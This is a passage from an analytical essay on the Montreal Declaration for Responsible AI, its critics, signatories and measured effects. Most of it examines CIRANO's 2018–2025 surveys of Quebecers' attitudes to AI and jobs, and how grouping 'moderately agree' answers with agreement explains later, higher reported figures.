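One objection is that the Declaration cannot be enforced. Codes of conduct for lawyers and engineers can be just as broad, but professional bodies can investigate complaints and impose penalties. Dilhac replied that the Declaration of Helsinki, on the ethics of medical research, is not binding either, and that his colleagues were working to turn the Montreal principles into industrial standards and digital human rights. The comparison is only partly fair, because Helsinki's influence comes in part from ethics committees and medical journals that expect researchers to follow it. The Montreal text would need similar support.

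Legal scholarship on responsible AI has also used the Declaration to illustrate two deeper problems, one of which is that it separates artificial from human intelligence too sharply. The preamble contrasts machines with the natural intelligence that once performed the same tasks. But a decision to refuse someone a visa or a benefit comes from databases, software, officials and agencies working together. On this view, a useful text would assign duties to everyone involved, including the people who build the database and those who train front-line staff.

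The criticism is largely right, because many clauses require AI systems to do something without specifying who must make sure of it. In places, though, the Declaration does cover more than the systems themselves, as in a clause that calls for decent working conditions at every stage, from mining to data processing and recycling.

The other problem is that the Declaration treats harm as a future risk, although algorithms were already affecting people at borders, in policing and in welfare offices. The workshop stories set in 2025 support this criticism. However, the equity principle forbids systems that "reproduce" discrimination, and the glossary warns that training data can reinforce outdated practices, so the drafters knew that AI learns from an unjust past. But they did not name existing systems that governments should stop using.

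Critics have also asked who decides when AI may cause "ill-being" for the sake of greater well-being. The clause doesn't require that the people who suffer also benefit, so readers have to look to the equity principle for that protection. A related but less convincing complaint is that the text condemns domination based on power, wealth or knowledge but leaves room for hierarchies of race and gender. The clause just before the one on domination forbids ethnic and sexual discrimination.

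### Signatures, tools and effects

The list of signatory organisations has grown from 277 in an earlier, undated version to 306. In the earlier version, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI listed a construction company, Quebec's order of land surveyors and the Liberal Party of Quebec. It also listed what looks like the same company twice, as "Prologue.AI" and "Prologue AI", so the totals may be slightly too high. The totals measure public support, not whether anyone changed how they build or use AI.

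Obvia's *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021) turned the ten principles into 41 questions for teams that design or manage AI systems. An unnamed organisation had commissioned the work. Teams answer each question on a scale from "a lot" to "no" and then suggest improvements. Under the prudence principle, for example, they consider whether their system has mechanisms to limit dangerous uses.

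The guide is easier to use than the Declaration but less demanding. It has no pass mark, and teams assess themselves. Marchildon and colleagues ask whether humans "make or validate" final decisions, so a quick approval might be enough. They do not ask about decisions to kill or about pooling risks. They thank Langlois and the late François Laviolette, both members of the scientific team. De Marcellis-Warin is neither an author nor among the people they thank by name.

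The only study of the Declaration's effects, Bretel's *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (2023), is small. Bretel, a doctoral student in AI ethics from Grenoble, contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations between September and December 2023, interviewed about ten, and studied company websites and other documents. Dilhac was one of the supervisors, so the study was not independent of the project.

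Some organisations had signed after painful experiences such as harassment, plagiarism or identity theft. Many organisations had little to do with computing and treated the Declaration as a general code of ethics. Respondents often used "responsibility" as a synonym for ethics, and they disagreed about who should bear it. One wanted suppliers and users to share it. Another thought designers should answer for every consequence of their algorithms, which goes further than the Declaration's clause on blame. The same respondent said its engineers delegated responsibility to an ethicist.

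Bretel concluded that AI organisations were interested in responsibility but still working out the ethical and legal problems they faced. Responsibility received the most attention of any principle, as expected in a study designed around it. The interviews showed that signatories understood responsibility, one of the Declaration's central terms, in very different ways. The study had about ten volunteers and no comparison with organisations that had not signed, so it cannot show that the Declaration changed anyone's behaviour.

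The drafters expected the text to change over time. Some of them met on 1 February 2023 to discuss how to apply it. Later that year, Bretel saw no need to update the Declaration's concepts, even for generative AI, but thought its recommendations might need changes. Obvia's guide, issued in English in October 2025, still used the ten principles of 2018. No revised Declaration is known, although one may exist.

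## Her surveys of Quebecers and how they compare with the consultation

While the workshops were under way, de Marcellis-Warin was also collecting evidence of how common such concerns about AI were among Quebecers in general, which the workshops couldn't show. From 5 to 10 April 2018, she and Ingrid Peignier, an engineer who directs projects at CIRANO, surveyed 1,013 Quebec adults online for the CIRANO Barometer. One of the two full-day workshops, in Quebec City, took place on the second day of the survey.

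### How the Barometer measures risk and acceptability

*Baromètre CIRANO 2018* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2018) covered 47 issues, from crowded emergency rooms to earthquakes. For each issue, respondents rated the risk to Quebec and their trust in the government to manage it. For 17 issues, such as mining and vaccination, they also rated the benefits and then chose one of four answers, from very favourable to completely opposed. This last question, which has no neutral option, is the Barometer's measure of social acceptability.

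These measures can diverge. In 2018, 65% of respondents favoured the use of connected devices such as smartwatches, and only 26% saw a large or very large risk in them. But 55% saw such a risk to the confidentiality of data online or through connected devices, and 18% trusted the government to manage the devices. Asking only whether people approved of the technology would have missed most of this unease.

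Answers can also change quickly. The share of Quebecers who saw floods as a large risk fell from 35% in 2011, just after major flooding, to 12% by 2016, then rose to 37% after the floods of spring 2017. The AI results likewise come from a single week, a few days after two fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles in the United States.

AI was not one of the Barometer's 47 issues. Respondents answered separate questions about it, mostly on employment, so there is no overall score for the risk or acceptability of AI to compare with those for, say, vaccination.

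### What Quebecers answered in 2018

Only 10% of respondents had no idea what AI was, but another 44% only thought they knew. They then rated 13 statements about "artificial intelligence and robots" on a five-point scale. Of the respondents, 53% agreed that many workers could lose their jobs, while 17% feared losing their own. About 35% were worried for themselves, and about the same share were worried for Quebec as a whole.

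The two figures on jobs are compatible. If one worker in six lost a job, many workers would be affected, but most people would still be right to expect to keep theirs. Retired people, who appear to have answered the question too, would also lower the second figure. The fear was more common among skilled and manual workers (27%) than in the whole sample, and more common among people who had finished only secondary school (20%) than among university graduates (11%).

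Respondents also chose priorities for governments from a list of eight options. Support for workers who might be laid off came first, at 54%, and CIRANO found no difference by income, region, occupation, education or language. Protection of personal data followed at 47%, then ethical oversight of AI at 42%. Another 6% wanted governments to stay out.

In CIRANO's 2018 press release *Quebecers are less worried about their own job*, de Marcellis-Warin concluded that Quebecers were "more curious than worried" about AI. The survey results support this in a narrow sense, since 45% said AI interested them and 35% said it worried them. But a person can be both interested and worried, and being interested in AI doesn't mean approving of it. Only 25% agreed that AI was a positive development for society, while 29% disagreed.

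The release also omitted that 65% of respondents thought AI could dehumanise some services, the highest agreement with any of the 13 statements. It left out the 42% who wanted ethical oversight too, although this was the result closest to the Declaration's purpose. CIRANO chose to present the study as one about jobs and training, and "more curious than worried" fits that subject better than it fits the full set of answers.

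### The margin of error and the definition of AI

For a random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 1,013 respondents, the margin is at most about 3.1 percentage points, when p is 50%. For the 17% who feared losing their jobs, it is about 2.3 points.

These margins are only nominal, because the sample was not random. The formula is valid only if every adult had a known chance of selection, but the polling firm filled quotas with people who answered online. CIRANO weighted the answers by age, region, sex, education, mother tongue and the presence of children. Weighting cannot correct for differences within those groups. If older people who answer online surveys are more comfortable with technology than other older people, the results will understate worry about AI.

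De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier gave the 3.1-point margin of error only as an indication of what a random sample of about the same size would have. *Intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), by Quebec's Académie de la transformation numérique, gives no margin of error, on the grounds that its survey was done online.

Results for small groups need even more caution. CIRANO reported that 22% of English speakers feared losing their jobs, compared with 15% of French speakers, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If English speakers made up about a tenth of the sample, as they did in 2025, there were only about 100 of them, and even in a random sample their figure would have a margin of error of eight points.

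The survey's definition of AI is a separate problem, because it may have made respondents more anxious by making AI sound harder to control. *Baromètre CIRANO 2018 Étude de cas sur l'intelligence artificielle* (De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2018) reproduces the definition, which described AI as a program or robot able to think for itself beyond its initial programming. The Declaration's glossary has a more modest definition, which refers to techniques that let a machine simulate human learning.

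Its examples could have had the opposite effect. Besides autonomous vehicles and robots that help doctors make decisions, they included smartwatches and phone-controlled heating, which few people find threatening and which don't need to think for themselves. The survey had no second group that read a different definition, so nobody can tell which effect was stronger. In any case, survey respondents and workshop participants weren't answering questions about quite the same thing, since the workshop participants heard an introduction to AI first.

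### Why the 2025 article has much higher figures

*Balancing risks and benefits* (2025), by Daniel Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Thierry Warin, combined the same survey with a 2021 survey of 1,000 people and a computer analysis of about 7.5 million tweets from the same period. The article reported that 82% of respondents were concerned about job losses, compared with 53% in 2018.

Public opinion need not have changed for the figure to rise this much. The middle answer on the French scale was *moyennement d'accord*, or "moderately agree". In 2018, CIRANO left these people out when it counted agreement. Adding them reproduces the article's figures almost exactly:

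| Statement about AI and robots, 2018 | Agree | Moderately agree | Sum | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could dehumanise some services | 65.3% | 20.6% | 85.9% | 86% |
| Will change many workers' tasks | 60.8% | 27.6% | 88.4% | 89% |
| Could cost many workers their jobs | 53.1% | 28.7% | 81.8% | 82% |
| Interests you | 45.2% | 34.2% | 79.4% | – |
| Is positive for society | 24.8% | 39.2% | 64.0% | – |
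| Worries you personally | 34.6% | 28.0% | 62.6% | – |
| Could cost you your job | 16.6% | 17.8% | 34.4% | – |

Rounding each share before adding gives 89% for workers' tasks as well (61 + 28), so the different grouping is very probably the explanation. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier had already used that grouping in places. When they wrote in 2018 that 68% of Quebecers saw benefits in immigration, they included the 36% who found it moderately beneficial.

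Either method of counting a middle answer worded as mild agreement is defensible, but the results need different descriptions. The 82% figure means that 82% saw at least some risk of widespread job losses, not that they firmly expected them. Comparing it with the earlier 53% doesn't show that fear grew. Under both methods, the 2018 results show that more people were interested than worried, and that far more feared for other people's jobs than for their own.

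The article's other figures seem to leave out moderate answers. Kouloukoui and colleagues described acceptance of connected devices as low, at 23%, although 65% of respondents were favourable in 2018. Their figure is close to the 21% who were *very* favourable that year. They also reported that 12% trusted the government on cybersecurity and 13% on privacy. In 2018, both figures were 10% excluding people with moderate trust, and would have been 41% including them. If the article counted moderate answers as concern but not as trust or acceptance, both choices made the public look more alarmed.

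In tweets about AI, Kouloukoui and colleagues found concern about ethics and the use of algorithms, which they called a "threat cloud". But people who post about AI are not a representative sample of the population, and a few very active accounts can produce many of the messages. Tweets are therefore more useful for finding worries missing from a questionnaire than for measuring how common those worries are.

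### Evidence since ChatGPT

In 2018, most respondents had little direct experience of AI. By early 2026, 52% of Quebec's internet users had tried a generative AI tool, up 19 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Université Laval's *Plus de la moitié des internautes du Québec utilisent un outil d'intelligence* (2026). Among users, 54% used one at least once a week. The 2018 answers therefore record what people expected of AI before it became an everyday tool.

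De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2025) surveyed 1,004 people in August 2025 for *Baromètre CIRANO 2025*. They repeated 11 of the 13 statements, this time about generative AI such as ChatGPT, and replaced the old definition with a more neutral one that describes a form of AI that creates text, images, sound or code from existing data. The report has chapters on the economy, social issues and natural resources, but none on the answers about AI.

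Even with the answers, a comparison with 2018 would be difficult, because both the technology and the definition had changed. It also couldn't show whether Quebecers were still more curious than worried, because CIRANO had dropped two statements, one about interest in AI and one about whether AI was positive for society.

The survey measured attitudes to connected devices in the same way each time, so the results can be compared across years. Support for the devices was 65% in 2018, 70% in 2021 and 65% in 2025. The share of respondents who trusted the government to manage them rose from 18% in 2018 to 29% in 2025. Attitudes to connected devices are a poor guide to attitudes to AI, but the figures show no sign of a general turn against digital technology.

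### What she recommends

In 2018, de Marcellis-Warin expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create others. Her main advice was to make a considerable effort to train Quebecers so that they could take part in the change. In an interview for Pieuvre.ca's *L'intelligence artificielle version québécoise* (2018), she added that governments and companies had to help people retrain. She welcomed the automation of repetitive and dangerous tasks, and gave radiology as an example of work where AI could be faster and more accurate. But she thought interpreting the data would always require a human.

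In her survey, about 60% of respondents were ready to take a course to adapt to technological change. The share was 71% among people with a graduate degree and 55% among skilled and manual workers, who were the most afraid of losing their jobs. Offering more courses may therefore mainly help people who are already well placed, unless governments also address what keeps others away, such as cost or lost wages.

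She also told Pieuvre.ca that experts should demystify AI and discuss its risks without being alarmist, to avoid damaging people's trust in technology. This reflects a wider aim of the Barometer, which compares people's fears with official data. In 2018, for instance, she and Peignier argued that Quebecers' growing concern about roads and bridges had more to do with visible roadworks than with the condition of the structures.

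That approach is harder to apply to AI, because there was no agreed set of facts to compare with people's fears. De Marcellis-Warin (2023), in *Intelligence artificielle et impacts sur l'emploi*, collected forecasts that differed widely. The OECD estimated that 9.2% of Canadian jobs could be fully automated, and the Brookfield Institute that 42% of Canadian workers were at high risk over the next 10 to 20 years. The forecasts measured different things, but the 53% of Quebecers who expected many job losses were well within the range of expert opinion. Avoiding alarmism is good advice if it means reporting that range honestly. Protecting trust is a weaker goal, because people should trust a technology only as much as it deserves.

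In the 2025 Barometer, she and Peignier also warned that generative AI makes false text, images and voices easier to produce. Fewer than half of their respondents felt able to identify disinformation. She and Peignier treated this lack of knowledge as a problem for democracy.

### Where the survey and the workshops agree

On jobs, the survey and the workshops support each other but cover different questions. The survey shows that support for laid-off workers was popular in every part of the population, which workshops could not have established. It doesn't show what kind of support people wanted or who should pay for it, which the workshop tables on work discussed. But there were only five such tables, and the consultation attracted many graduates, who were less likely than other Quebecers to fear for their own jobs. The workshops may therefore have given employment less attention than a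 typical group of Quebecers would have.

Training, by contrast, was more popular in the workshops than in the survey. Most workshop tables proposed it, but only 34% of survey respondents made funding for companies to train staff a priority, and 16% chose digital education programmes. Part of the gap comes from the method, because tables could propose several measures while respondents had to prioritise among eight. But younger and better-educated respondents were the most willing to train, and the workshops were filled with people like them, so workshop participants were probably more enthusiastic about training than the public.

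Privacy was a major concern in both the survey and the workshops. In the survey, 47% wanted governments to make data protection a priority. That is better evidence than the workshops provide that the concern was widespread, but the workshops are more informative about what people would accept in exchange for their data.

The survey also helps to explain why workshop participants wanted oversight of AI. Fifty-three percent of respondents had little or no trust in the government to manage data privacy, yet almost nobody wanted governments to do nothing about AI. Workshop participants asked for legal rules and for independent bodies to supervise AI, which is a reasonable position for people who want public action but doubt the state's ability to carry it out. The survey didn't offer an independent body as an option, so it can't show whether most Quebecers would have supported one.

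The survey results match the consultation most closely on human contact. Workshop participants feared losing it, and 65% of survey respondents thought AI could dehumanise services. On this point, the survey is evidence against the objection that the workshops recorded only the worries of an educated minority.

The workshops also raised subjects that CIRANO left out of its survey questions on AI. These included consent, transparency, shared responsibility and the environment, which Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2018) used as headings in its account of participants' concerns. Responsibility was the value that came up at the most tables.

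### Did the survey influence the Declaration?

CIRANO had the AI results by 11 June 2018, almost six months before the Declaration's final text, and experts discussed some of them that month at a panel on AI governance in Montreal. De Marcellis-Warin and her colleague Christophe Mondin were both involved in the project, so she could easily have told the other drafters what she had found.

No known document shows that de Marcellis-Warin shared her survey data with the Declaration's drafters, or that they used it. She and Peignier do not mention the Declaration in the 2018 Barometer report, and they presented the AI study as part of CIRANO's own research on the digital transformation of Quebec. The documented connections between her surveys and the Declaration are overlapping people, timing and themes.

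The shared themes are weak evidence that the survey influenced the Declaration, because the organisers had other sources for them. Privacy was in the draft five months before the survey began, and the fear of losing human contact came up in the workshops. The survey's most popular demand, help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, did not become a principle.
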